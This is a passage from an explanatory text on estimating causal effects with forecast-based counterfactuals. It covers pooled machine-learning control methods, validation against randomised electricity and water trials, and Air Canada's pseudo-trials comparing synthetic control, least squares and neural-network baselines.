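Burlig and colleagues could fit separate models for each school because they had hundreds of days for each. With five yearly figures per town, separate models would fail in the same way as the polynomials fitted to five years of German deaths. The control method instead fits one model to all the units together:

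outcome without the event = h(the unit's past outcomes, predictors) + noise

Here h can be any function produced by a machine-learning algorithm, such as a LASSO or a forest. With 500 towns and five years, there are up to 2,500 observations for training the model.

The drawback is that this approach assumes h is the same for every unit. Any variation that a town's past outcomes and predictors don't explain must be noise. If some towns have a lasting advantage that neither captures, the model's forecasts for them will be too low every year. These errors may cancel in the national average, but they distort the estimated effects for individual towns. Cerqua and colleagues suggest checking how well the pooled model fits before the event, and adding information about groups of units if the fit is poor.

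The method also assumes that people did not react to the event in advance, which a placebo test can check. The effect must be an amount added to the counterfactual. If an event changes outcomes by a percentage, the analyst can first take logarithms of the outcomes.

Unlike most methods that use a control group, the control method allows units to affect each other. During the pandemic, an area with few intensive-care beds might send patients to a neighbouring area, where deaths then rise. Using the neighbour as a control would understate the effect, because the pandemic raised deaths there too. The control method includes the transferred deaths in its estimate for the neighbour, so it measures the total effect on each area but cannot separate the direct effect from the spillover.

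To forecast more than one period ahead, analysts usually feed the model its own forecasts in place of the outcomes that the event has changed. This works if h, the function that forecasts each period's outcome from the previous one, is linear, but it introduces a bias if h is curved. Suppose h(y) = y²/100, and without the event next year's outcome would be 80 or 120 with equal probability. Feeding in the average, 100, gives a forecast of 100 for the year after. The correct forecast is 104, the average of h(80) = 64 and h(120) = 144. Cerqua and colleagues therefore allow a different function for each number of periods ahead.

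### Cross-validation with few periods

The method's panel cross-validation is a rolling-origin test on all the units at once. Suppose the data for the 500 towns run from 2013 to 2019 and the event happens in 2020. If the first test year is 2016, the test gives 4 × 500 = 2,000 forecast errors for each algorithm, which is plenty for comparing how well the algorithms predict differences between towns. But those errors come from only four years. If a national recession lowered incomes everywhere in 2018, all 500 errors for that year share its effect, so the test gives little evidence of how far the national average might differ from its forecast in an ordinary year.

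The confidence intervals have the same limitation. Cerqua and colleagues use a block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of data so that related observations stay together. Suppose the forecast errors of 400 towns have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 5/√400 = 0.25, and the interval extends about half a point on either side. If an unrelated national shock lowers every town's outcome by 2 points, every resampled set of towns includes that shock, so the whole interval moves by 2 points without getting wider. Adding more towns narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the 2-point error.

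### Simulated data and Italian schools

In the simulations, each outcome depends on the previous one multiplied by a coefficient. A disturbance fades over time with a coefficient of 0.8, but in a more difficult case the coefficient is 1.2, so the disturbance grows by a fifth every period and outcomes grow without limit. Cerqua and colleagues found about the same bias and interval coverage (how often the intervals contain the true effect) in both cases.

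This result is useful because tree models cannot continue a trend and would do badly with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear rule can multiply the latest value by 1.2 at any level, so choosing among several algorithms protects against this failure, provided at least one is suitable. The test is still favourable to the method, because the simulated outcomes follow a rule based on past values, as the method assumes.

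The main application estimates how the covid-19 pandemic affected students' performance in Italy's local labour markets, which are areas where most residents both live and work. The pandemic reached all of them, so there was no control group. The study forecasts only one period ahead, which avoids the problem with curved functions. Cerqua and colleagues found that performance generally fell, most of all in areas that already had high unemployment and inequality and low education.

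To find these patterns, they used a regression tree like the ones for air pollution, but with the estimated effect in each area as the outcome. With this method, researchers don't have to decide in advance which characteristics to test.

The finding about differences between areas is more secure than the finding about the average. If the test was harder that year, results would fall across Italy, and the method would attribute the whole fall to the pandemic. But if the harder test lowered results equally everywhere, the gap between rich and poor areas would stay the same. Comparing areas therefore removes shocks that affect all of them equally, much as comparing with untreated schools did in California, but it measures only how much more the pandemic hurt some areas than others.

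The comparison would be misleading if poorer areas had already been falling behind in a way the pooled model missed. An analyst can check this by forecasting the last pre-pandemic year from earlier data and growing the same tree on the errors. If the tree again picks out areas with high unemployment, part of the widening gap began before the pandemic.

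## A randomised electricity-pricing trial as a test of the method

In the cases so far, nobody knew the true effect of the event, so analysts could test their forecasts only on ordinary times or on places the event had missed. A randomised controlled trial allows a more direct test. Researchers choose the treated households at random, so the others, called the control group, differ from them only by chance. Both groups have the same weather and holidays, so the control group's electricity use during the event period shows roughly what the treated group would have used without the treatment.

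An analyst can set the control group aside, forecast the treated group's use from other data, and compare the resulting estimate with the trial's. Write Y for the treated group's average use, F for the forecast and K for the control group's average use. The forecast-based estimate is Y − F, the trial's is Y − K, and the difference between them is

(Y − F) − (Y − K) = K − F

The treated group's use cancels out, so the test measures how well the forecast predicts the control group's use during the event. The remaining gap is forecast error plus any chance difference between the two groups. Colantoni's student paper *Testing the validity of machine learning counterfactual prediction methods* (2023) traces this kind of test to Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme.

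### Critical-peak pricing in Austin

On hot afternoons, air conditioners push up electricity demand, so utilities have to run their most expensive power plants. Critical-peak pricing raises the price for just those hours. *Field Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Pricing on Residential Electricity Conservation* (Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle, 2023) reports a test of it in Austin, Texas, with Pecan Street, a non-profit organisation. On 27 days in the summers of 2013 and 2014, electricity cost some households 64 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m., instead of the usual 11 or 12 cents. The researchers used temperature forecasts to choose the days, and the households got a text message 24 hours ahead.

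Pecan Street is not a utility and could not change real bills, so it kept a separate account for each household, worked out a second bill at the trial's prices, and added or deducted the difference. In the spring and late autumn, the same households paid 2.65 cents at night. This matters for a forecast because those months were not business as usual for the pricing group, and some of its members moved their electric-car charging to the night.

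The trial had 256 households, all volunteers from Mueller, a neighbourhood of fairly new homes. The effects are changes in average power use during the event hours, in kilowatts (kW), with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Group | Households | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 62 | Text message and the 64-cent price | −0.39 (−0.586 to −0.194) |
| Text and recommendation | 46 | Text message with a tip, such as using less air conditioning | Not significant (−0.197 to 0.117) |
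| Text | 47 | Text message announcing the event | Not significant |
| Portal | 44 | Website showing the use of each appliance | Not significant |
| Control | 57 | None | |

The control group used 2.79 kW on average in these hours, so the price lowered use by 14 percent, with an interval of 7 to 21 percent. Air conditioning accounted for about three quarters of the reduction. In a placebo test of the randomisation, the pricing and control groups' use did not differ significantly in any hour of summer days without an event.

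The result for the information groups is less certain than it looks, because the interval for the text with a recommendation extends to a reduction of 0.197 kW. That is about as large as the smallest effect in the interval for pricing. Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect of information.

### Forecasts in place of the control group

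*RCTs against the Machine* (Prest, Wichman and Palmer, 2023) used the Pecan Street data to test whether forecasts could have given the same answers as the trial. An article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, describes the method. The researchers forecast each household's electricity use without the treatment, subtracted the forecast from actual use, and ran a regression on the differences. Burlig and colleagues used the same general approach for schools.

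Prest and colleagues used the LASSO and two tree models: random forests and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosting. They applied each algorithm to three sets of households. The first was the full trial, with its control group. The second combined the treated households with neighbours outside the trial, as a researcher might do without a randomised control group. The third contained only treated households, like the data an analyst would have when studying a lockdown.

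All three algorithms reproduced the trial's results in all three sets, finding a significant reduction from pricing, close to the trial's 14 percent, and no effect from any of the information treatments. An ordinary regression that compared treated households with the untreated neighbours did equally well. Machine learning was therefore useful mainly when there were no untreated households to compare with.

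The algorithms differed in how accurately they predicted electricity use, but they gave nearly the same estimated effects, and the most accurate model had no clear advantage. Forecast errors average out, which helps explain why. Suppose a model typically misses a single household's use on a single afternoon by 1 kW, because no model can predict when a family will run the dryer. The pricing group has 62 households and 27 events, which makes 1,674 household-afternoons. If the errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1/√1,674 = 0.024 kW. For a less accurate model that typically misses by 1.2 kW, the average is off by 0.029 kW, so the choice between them hardly matters for an effect of 0.39 kW.

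Averaging does not remove bias, as the kiosk example showed. If the better model also forecasts 0.1 kW too low on every event day, its root-mean-square error rises only from 1 kW to √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005 kW, but its estimate of the reduction falls by a quarter, from 0.39 to 0.29 kW. An analyst choosing a baseline for peak events should therefore check the average signed error on the hottest untreated afternoons.

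### How hard the test was

The match with the trial's 14 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because the trial's interval is wide. Event days were among the hottest of the two summers, so a model trained only on treated households' ordinary days might have had no data from days that hot. If this made the baseline 0.15 kW too low, the estimated reduction would be 0.24 kW instead of 0.39 kW. That is nearly 40 percent too small but still inside the trial's interval.

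The information groups provide a sharper check because they went through the same 27 hot afternoons and hardly changed their behaviour. If the forecasts had been 0.15 kW too low on those days, all three groups would have appeared to increase their use by about that much. None of them showed an effect, which suggests that the forecasts had no large bias in extreme heat. Most event studies lack a placebo group like this, observed during the event.

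Prest, Wichman and Palmer drew a narrower conclusion in the published article than in their working paper, *RCTs Against the Machine* (2021). They first asked how well machine-learning forecasts can estimate causal effects in general. In the article, they limited the question to electricity demand and added "in that setting" to their finding that machine learning offers little benefit when there are untreated households to compare with. The main results are the same, but the narrower wording is justified because the evidence comes from one neighbourhood and one kind of event.

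### What made the peak events easy to forecast

June to September of the two years contain 244 days, of which 27 had events. The other 217 days cover the same households in the same season, so the analyst can compare the forecast's error on an event day with its error on ordinary days in the same weeks. Slow changes mostly cancel in this comparison. If a household's use is falling by 0.8 percent a year, it falls by only about 0.03 percent in a fortnight. A lockdown that lasts for months contains no ordinary days, so the analyst cannot check the forecast again until it ends.

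The effect of a short event can be hard to measure because people may also change their behaviour in the hours around it. *Go for the Silver?* compared common methods with large randomised trials of time-based electricity prices and found that several were biased. One of these, a baseline used by energy companies, averages a household's use on three of the last five days, then adjusts that average using the household's use on the event day before the event starts. It tended to underestimate the effect of the higher prices.

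Suppose a household would have used 3 kW in the morning and 4 kW in the late afternoon. After the warning, it turns its air conditioner down for the whole day and uses 2.8 kW in the morning and 3.6 kW in the late afternoon. The true reduction during the event is 0.4 kW. The adjustment treats the low morning figure as a sign of a low-use day and lowers the afternoon baseline from 4 to 3.8 kW, so the estimated reduction is only 0.2 kW. A household that cools its home in advance causes the opposite error, because its high morning use raises the baseline.

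Burkhardt and colleagues looked for both kinds of behaviour in Austin and found neither. Total use fell on event days with no shift to other hours, and leaving out the two hours before and after each event barely changed the result. This made the Austin data easier to forecast than data from some other pricing trials would be.

*Go for the Silver?* also found that difference-in-differences tended to underestimate the effect and that regression discontinuity tended to overestimate it. The bias from comparing different kinds of people was larger when households had to sign up for the new price than when they got it automatically. In Austin, a comparison with neighbours outside the trial gave the right answer. This may be because the neighbours lived in similar homes of similar age, and an analyst elsewhere cannot count on finding such a close match.

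### Treatments that last for months

Fewer studies have tested forecasts over longer periods. Colantoni used a trial in rural Costa Rica, in which researchers fitted water-saving shower heads and taps in 870 of 1,310 homes. In *No Customer Left Behind*, Banta, Monohon and colleagues (2026) used a trial in which Tacoma Power, a utility in Washington State, sent out home energy reports, which compare a household's electricity use with that of similar homes. The table compares each trial's estimate with the one obtained without the randomised control group.

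| Treatment | Period measured | Reduction in the trial | Reduction without the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak price, Austin | 27 events of 3 hours | 14% | Close to 14% with all three algorithms |
| Information, Austin | 27 events of 3 hours | None detected | None detected |
| Water-saving devices, Costa Rica | 16 months | 2.13 m³ a month | 1.73 m³ with XGBoost |
| Home energy reports, Tacoma | Annual savings | 72 kWh a year | 84 kWh with forecasts and matched homes |

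In Costa Rica, Colantoni trained XGBoost on the treated homes' monthly water use from January 2013 to April 2015, using weather, month and household characteristics as predictors, and forecast their use to September 2016. A regression on the forecast errors, with a constant for each household, gave an estimated saving 19 percent below the trial's. Replacing XGBoost with linear regression brought the estimate closer to the trial's, although researchers often choose flexible models because they predict better.

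Colantoni tested whether the gap between the estimates was significantly smaller than a chosen tolerance and whether it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tolerance was a tenth of the standard deviation of monthly water use, or about 1.6 m³. This is lenient, because it is three quarters of the effect that the trial measured. The estimates would still have passed with a tolerance as small as about 1.1 m³, so the forecast was probably not wrong by more than about half the effect.

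The trial's conditions also favoured a forecast. Water use in the control group did not change significantly after the treatment began, so no outside event disturbed the comparison. The constant for each household removed any steady error in its forecast, and the model only had to get the seasons and the weather roughly right. A linear regression can do this, which probably explains why the more complex model added nothing. In a placebo test, Colantoni ran the whole procedure on the control group and found no significant effect.

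Conditions changed more at Central Electric Cooperative, a small Oregon utility that began e-mailing home energy reports in December 2023. It sent them to every customer with an e-mail address who had not opted out, so there was no randomised control group. Banta and colleagues found that participants used about 1,000 kWh less in the next year than in the year before, ten times the expected saving. Adjusting for the weather reduced the fall to 298 kWh, or 1.5 percent of annual use. But customers who did not get the reports also used 159 kWh less after the same adjustment, which leaves about 139 kWh attributable to the reports.

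A forecast based only on the participants and the weather would therefore have more than doubled the estimated saving. The background fall of 159 kWh is about 0.8 percent of a participant's annual use. An error of that size would matter little when measuring a 14 percent reduction, but it is larger than the effect of the reports and about a quarter of the 3 percent reduction that Benatia and Gingras estimated for New York's first pandemic year.

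Banta and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a separate hourly model to each home and matching each participant with a non-participant who used electricity similarly. They then subtracted the non-participant's forecast error from the participant's, much as Burlig and colleagues did for schools. They tested this method on the Tacoma trial, pretending that the only untreated customers were those without an e-mail address. Their estimate of 84 kWh is close to the trial's 72 kWh, but its p-value of 0.20 implies a 95 percent interval from about −45 to 212 kWh. With an interval that wide, even an inaccurate method could have come this close by luck.

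In Oregon, the result also depended heavily on how Banta and colleagues matched homes. Pairing homes by their monthly electricity use gave a saving of 65 kWh, which was not significant. Pairing them by patterns in their hourly use gave 120 to 136 kWh. Banta and colleagues prefer the larger figures, but without a trial in Oregon, no one can confirm that they are more accurate. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, found a similar dependence in software. They compared a randomised release of a new feature with a group of users who had chosen to switch it on, and needed careful modelling choices to recover the feature's effect from the second group.

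Forecasts did fail in an earlier test on home energy reports. Banta and colleagues describe a 2015 study for PG&E that compared three methods with a large randomised trial. Matching treated households with similar untreated ones overstated the savings by 89 percent. A time-series forecast and a regression-tree model gave highly unstable estimates. None of the methods used hourly data, which may have contributed. The reports also usually save only 1 to 2 percent of a household's electricity, so even a small forecast error could be larger than the saving.

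Simple trend forecasts have a mixed record too. Colantoni found four studies that compared a randomised trial with an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event. In two of them, including the only one from the social sciences, some of the estimates did not match. The estimates matched in the other two, which were both drug trials.

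## A revenue trial at Air Canada

The peak price in Austin cut electricity use by 14 percent, which was large enough to detect despite a forecast error of a few percent. Airlines look for much smaller effects when they improve a revenue management system, the software that forecasts demand on each route and decides how many seats to sell at each price. An improvement may add only 1 to 3 percent to revenue, which is valuable but hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

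Air Canada planned to try a new demand-forecasting algorithm on some routes before using it on the whole network. In *Assessing the Impact* (2021), Laage, Frejinger and colleagues tested beforehand whether a business-as-usual forecast of revenue would be accurate enough to measure the algorithm's effect.

Airlines often use revenue from the same period a year earlier as the baseline. When the researchers tested this baseline on periods in which nothing had changed, it was wrong by 7 to 10 percent every time. If steady growth caused these errors, the researchers could have removed most of the error by adding a typical year's growth to the baseline, but they would have had to assume that growth would continue at that pace.

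*Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* (Talluri, Castejon and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial with the same problem at the Spanish airline Iberia. For nine months, four systems took turns controlling the same flights, a week at a time. Revenue per seat was 11 to 18 percent higher than a year earlier under every system, including the old one. But it had also risen 9 to 17 percent on other flights on the same routes, which the old system controlled throughout. Subtracting those gains left only 1.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Each system had only about nine weeks of data, too little to average out the differences between weeks.

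### Choosing routes the trial would not affect

Laage and colleagues worked with Air Canada to choose trial routes that would represent the North American market. The 15 pairs of cities, or 30 routes counting each direction separately, brought in about 7 percent of the airline's revenue.

The outcome was the revenue from bookings made each day, whatever the flight date. Passengers can book about a year ahead, so many seats on flights during a six-month trial would already have been on sale under the old algorithm. Counting revenue by flight date would therefore understate the effect.

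The baseline came from control routes, which kept the old algorithm. Routes in an airline network share planes and passengers, so a change on one can affect others. Suppose the new algorithm raises revenue on the trial routes by 2 percent, partly by drawing passengers from control routes, whose revenue falls by 1 percent. The baseline is then 1 percent too low, and the estimated effect is 3 percent. If the trial instead brings extra connecting passengers to the control routes and raises their revenue by 1 percent, the estimate is only 1 percent.

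To prevent this, the researchers excluded

- routes that start or end near an airport on a trial route
- routes on which at least 5 percent of itineraries share a flight with a trial route
- seasonal routes, and routes with no revenue on more than 85 percent of days (these are too unlike the trial routes to be useful).

For each trial route, they then kept the 40 remaining routes whose revenue correlated most strongly with its own. Some routes were kept for more than one trial route, so there were 317 control routes in total. The data covered 2,615 days from January 2013 to February 2020.

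The rules have a drawback, because nearby routes are often the best predictors. Demand from Montreal to New York probably predicts demand from Montreal to Boston better than demand on a route in western Canada does. At Iberia, the control flights served the same cities as the trial flights, which made them good predictors. But Talluri and colleagues then had to check whether the new systems had just moved passengers from the control flights to the trial flights.

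### Forecasting a route from other routes

Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, showed that several methods for using control units share one formula:

forecast = μ + w₁ × (control route 1) + w₂ × (control route 2) + …

They differ in what values they allow for the constant μ and the weights. The table gives invented daily revenue in thousands of dollars.

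| Day | Control route A | Control route B | Trial route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial, day 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Before the trial, day 2 | 12 | 20 | 34 |
| Before the trial, day 3 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| During the trial | 13 | 28 | ? |

Difference-in-differences gives the control routes equal weights that add up to 1, then adds a constant gap, μ. Before the trial, A and B average 16 and the trial route averages 32, so μ is 16. During the trial, A and B average 20.5, so the forecast is 20.5 + 16 = 36.5.

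Synthetic control sets μ to zero and chooses the weights that best reproduce the treated unit's past. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains that these restrictions prevent extrapolation, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the control units. They also usually leave only a few controls with any weight, so it is easy to see which controls the forecast is based on.

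In the example, the trial route earns more than either control, so the best synthetic control puts all its weight on B and forecasts only 28. Abadie warns that outcomes may need rescaling when units differ in size. If the analyst divides each route's revenue by its own average before the trial, a weighted average of 2/3 A and 1/3 B matches the trial route on all three days. The forecast is then 1.25 times the trial route's average, or 40.

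Ordinary least squares puts no restrictions on the weights. It gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0.5, with μ at zero, and also forecasts 40. It fits the three days perfectly, but this proves little because it estimated three numbers from them. Doudchenko and Imbens describe a study of California's anti-smoking programme that had 29 control states but only 17 earlier years. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit those years perfectly, so restrictions on the weights are essential. Air Canada had 317 control routes and more than 2,100 days before its first test period, so least squares could estimate the weights with little overfitting.

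Laage and colleagues also tried two methods that limit overfitting in other ways. The elastic net combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. Robust synthetic control breaks the control routes' revenue down into patterns they share, such as a summer peak. It discards the weakest patterns as noise and runs a ridge regression on the rest.

Matrix completion, which Athey, Bayati and colleagues (2017) developed in *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models*, treats the counterfactual as missing data. The data form a table with a row for each route and a column for each day. The cells for trial routes during the trial are blank, because nobody can observe what those routes would have earned under the old algorithm. If a trial route has always earned twice as much as another route, and the other earns 50 today, the blank should be 100. With many routes, the method finds a table that fits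 the known cells closely using as few shared patterns as possible. It penalises the total strength of the patterns, which removes weak ones much as the LASSO removes weak predictors.

### The neural network

All the methods so far use weighted sums, but a neural network can also represent curved relationships, as the New York study showed. The Air Canada network's inputs were the control routes' revenue on the same day and several earlier days, the day of the week, and the week of the year. Earlier revenue is safe to use as a predictor here because it comes from routes outside the trial. The researchers represented the calendar as points on a circle, so that week 52 is next to week 1. One network had 30 outputs, one for each trial route, so it could use what the routes have in common.

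During training, the researchers multiplied all the revenue in each example, for both control and trial routes, by the same random factor. This encourages forecasts that rise in proportion to the control routes' revenue, which should help when revenue grows beyond its past range.

They also kept the data in time order:

1. They trained networks with many different settings, such as size and learning rate, on the earlier part of the data and measured the error on the later part.
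2. They stopped training each network when its error on the later part began to rise, and recorded how many passes through the data it had made.
3. They took the 15 settings with the lowest errors and retrained each on both parts together, for the recorded number of passes.
4. They averaged the 15 forecasts.

Step 2, called early stopping, works like the rule for when to stop adding trees in boosting. If the error on the later data is 9, 6, 5, 4.8 and 5.1 percent after successive passes, the best number of passes is four. The researchers need this number in step 3 because they no longer have held-out data for deciding when to stop.

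Averaging reduces variance, as in a random forest, and makes the forecast less dependent on which network happened to suit the later data best.

Choosing a model by how closely it matches the past is risky even for simple methods. In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) ran simulations based on data from Alaska and found that the error before an event is not a reliable way to choose between versions of synthetic control. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022) also make preventing overfitting a main part of their advice in *Synthetic Controls in Action*. Laage and colleagues instead compared their models on held-out periods.

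### CausalImpact

Many companies use a ready-made tool instead of building their own models. The best known is CausalImpact, a free package from Google, whose method Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) describe in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*. In its simplest form the model is

- outcome today = level today + weighted sum of control series + noise
- level tomorrow = level today + a small random step

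The random steps let the baseline drift, so the interval around the forecast widens over time. The model also gives each control series some probability of having a weight of exactly zero and averages forecasts over many combinations of controls. The analyst gets a range for the total effect as well as a single estimate.

Brodersen and colleagues checked the method against a randomised trial in which an advertiser ran Google ads for six weeks in 95 of 190 US market areas. The usual analysis of the trial found 84,700 extra clicks. The method estimated 88,400 using the areas without ads as controls, and 85,900 using only web searches for keywords from the advertiser's industry. The second estimate, a rise of 21 percent, had a 95 percent interval from 12 to 30 percent. In simulations with a six-month campaign, the method missed a rise of 1 percent about 90 percent of the time. The simulated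 data were noisier than Air Canada's total revenue, so the method might do better there, but it isn't guaranteed to detect small effects.

The tool's guide, *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, recommends a placebo test on an imaginary event in the past. Laage and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own models.

### Fifteen trials in which nothing happened

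They picked 15 random six-month periods between November 2018 and February 2020, before the new algorithm was in use. For each of these pseudo-trials, they forecast revenue on the 30 trial routes and compared the forecast with actual revenue. Each model either forecast the routes' total directly or forecast every route separately and added up the results. The table shows the average percentage error for a single day's total and for the six-month total.

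| Model | One day, total forecast directly | One day, routes forecast separately | Six months, total forecast directly | Six months, routes forecast separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Robust synthetic control | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic control | 3.6% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Neural network | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Elastic net | 8.6% | 8.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
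| Matrix completion | 44.2% | 7.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Difference-in-differences | 38.3% | 25.9% | not reported | not reported |

The six-month errors are smaller than the daily ones because errors on different days partly cancel. Combining routes reduces the error for the same reason. On a single route, even the most accurate model's forecast of a day's revenue was off by 13 percent on average.

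Difference-in-differences did badly because it gives every control route the same weight. The average control route might gain $10,000 on a busy day when the 30 trial routes together gain $500,000, and the constant that the method adds cannot make up a difference that changes from day to day. Matrix completion also had difficulty predicting a total so much larger than any control route's revenue. Synthetic control should have had the same difficulty, since no weighted average of single routes can reach the total of 30. Laage and colleagues do not explain why its error was only 3.6 percent, but they may have rescaled the data for this model.

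Least squares is an elastic net with a penalty of zero, so the elastic net's larger error means that the procedure for setting the penalty chose one that was too strong. Shrinking the weights can also bias the forecast downward when revenue is growing. If revenue is 20 percent above its average in the training data and the penalty has shrunk every weight by a tenth, the forecast is only 18 percent above that average, which is about 1.7 percent too low. The elastic net did consistently forecast too little revenue in the pseudo-trials.

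The network's error of 1.0 percent is too close to the 1.1 percent for least squares to show that the network is better. The 15 periods overlap heavily, because 16 months contain only two separate six-month periods. Least squares was also more accurate on single days, and it is far simpler to fit. Both errors may be slightly too low, because the researchers had tried larger sets of control routes and reported the set that performed best.

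### Adding an effect of known size

Laage and colleagues then took one pseudo-trial and multiplied each day's actual revenue by a random factor that averaged slightly more than 1, to simulate an increase from the new algorithm. They forecast each route separately with three of the models and checked how much of this known effect they could recover with each.

| True effect | Least squares | Robust synthetic control | Neural network |
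|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 5.1% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

Each model is wrong by nearly the same amount in every row, because adding revenue changes the true effect but not the forecast error. The four rows therefore amount to one test of each model's accuracy.

This pseudo-trial was also easier to forecast than average, with least squares missing by about 0.5 points compared with an average of 1.1 percent over all 15 periods. With an error of 1.1 percent, a true gain of 1 percent could look like a gain of 2.1 percent or a loss of 0.1 percent.

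### The smallest effect a trial can detect

The errors in the pseudo-trials show how large an effect must be for the airline to expect to detect it. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times their average size. For least squares, the average size is 1.1 percent of revenue, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 percent.

By the usual rule, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which is 2.7 percent here. But if the true effect were exactly 2.7 percent, half of the estimates would fall below that limit. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard deviations, so

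smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.9 percent

This is larger than the 1 to 3 percent gain an airline might expect. A true gain of 2 percent would give a significant result only about three times in ten. The comparison is still much better than one with the previous year's revenue, but it falls short of the goal.

Laage and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that the trial would probably detect an effect of 2 percent or more. They calculated a 99 percent interval for the least-squares forecast that was 2.2 percentage points wide. The interval extends 1.1 points on either side of the forecast, equal to the average error in the pseudo-trials, so it would miss the true value in roughly two out of five cases instead of one in a hundred.

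The interval is too narrow because, like Benatia's standard errors for New York, it is calculated as if each day's error were independent of the others. Laage and colleagues state this assumption, but if a competitor starts flying one of the trial routes, for example, the forecast can be wrong in the same direction for months.

The difference matters when choosing how long the trial should run. Suppose the forecast error has one part that lasts for the whole trial, with a standard deviation of b, and another part that is new every day, with a standard deviation of d. Over n days, the error in the total has

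standard deviation = √(b² + d²/n)

Setting b = 1.35 percent and d = 4.0 percent roughly reproduces the errors of least squares, both for single days and for six months. The table compares this case with one where all errors are independent.

| Length of trial | Smallest detectable effect if daily errors are independent | Smallest detectable effect if part of the error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4.5% | 5.7% |
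| 30 days | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 90 days | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 181 days | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| 365 days | 0.6% | 3.8% |

If errors are independent, a trial four times as long can detect an effect half as large. If part of the error lasts for the whole trial, extending the trial from one month to six hardly helps. Real errors probably fall between these cases, since few last exactly as long as the trial.

Laage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shortened the pseudo-trials. In the example they discuss in detail, least squares was within 2 percent of actual revenue after 10 days, and the network was within 1 percent after 84 days. They reasonably concluded that a trial could be shorter than six months, but a shorter trial is no better at detecting a 2 percent effect.

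Reducing the lasting error would help more. Robust synthetic control consistently forecast too little revenue, so the airline could add the average shortfall to the forecast. But the shortfall may be less consistent than it looks, because the periods overlap and a single bad quarter can affect most of them. Air Canada could also have switched the new algorithm on and off every few weeks, much as Iberia did. An error that lasts for months affects the weeks with and without the algorithm about equally, so it mostly cancels when they are compared. The weeks would still not be fully separate, because seats sold under one algorithm limit what the other can sell.

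### The pandemic

Air Canada started the real trial, but the covid-19 pandemic arrived while it was running. Revenue collapsed and the airline changed which flights it operated, so Laage and colleagues could not measure the new algorithm's effect.

Control routes protect an estimate from an outside event only if they respond to it in the same way as the trial routes. Suppose both groups would normally earn 100. The pandemic reduces the control routes to 10, and would have reduced the trial routes to 8 under the old algorithm. The new algorithm raises revenue by 2 percent, so the trial routes earn 8.16. The baseline from the control routes is 10, so the new algorithm appears to have reduced revenue on the trial routes by about 18 percent.

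In normal times, a gap of 2 points between the two groups would cause an error of only about 2 percent, but here it causes a far larger one because the remaining revenue is so small. The pseudo-trials could not have revealed this risk because they all used data from before the pandemic.

The airline could have analysed only the weeks before the pandemic, when the relationships between routes still held. But even with a full month of undisturbed data, the smallest detectable effect would have been between 2.2 and 4.3 percent, depending on how long the forecast errors last.
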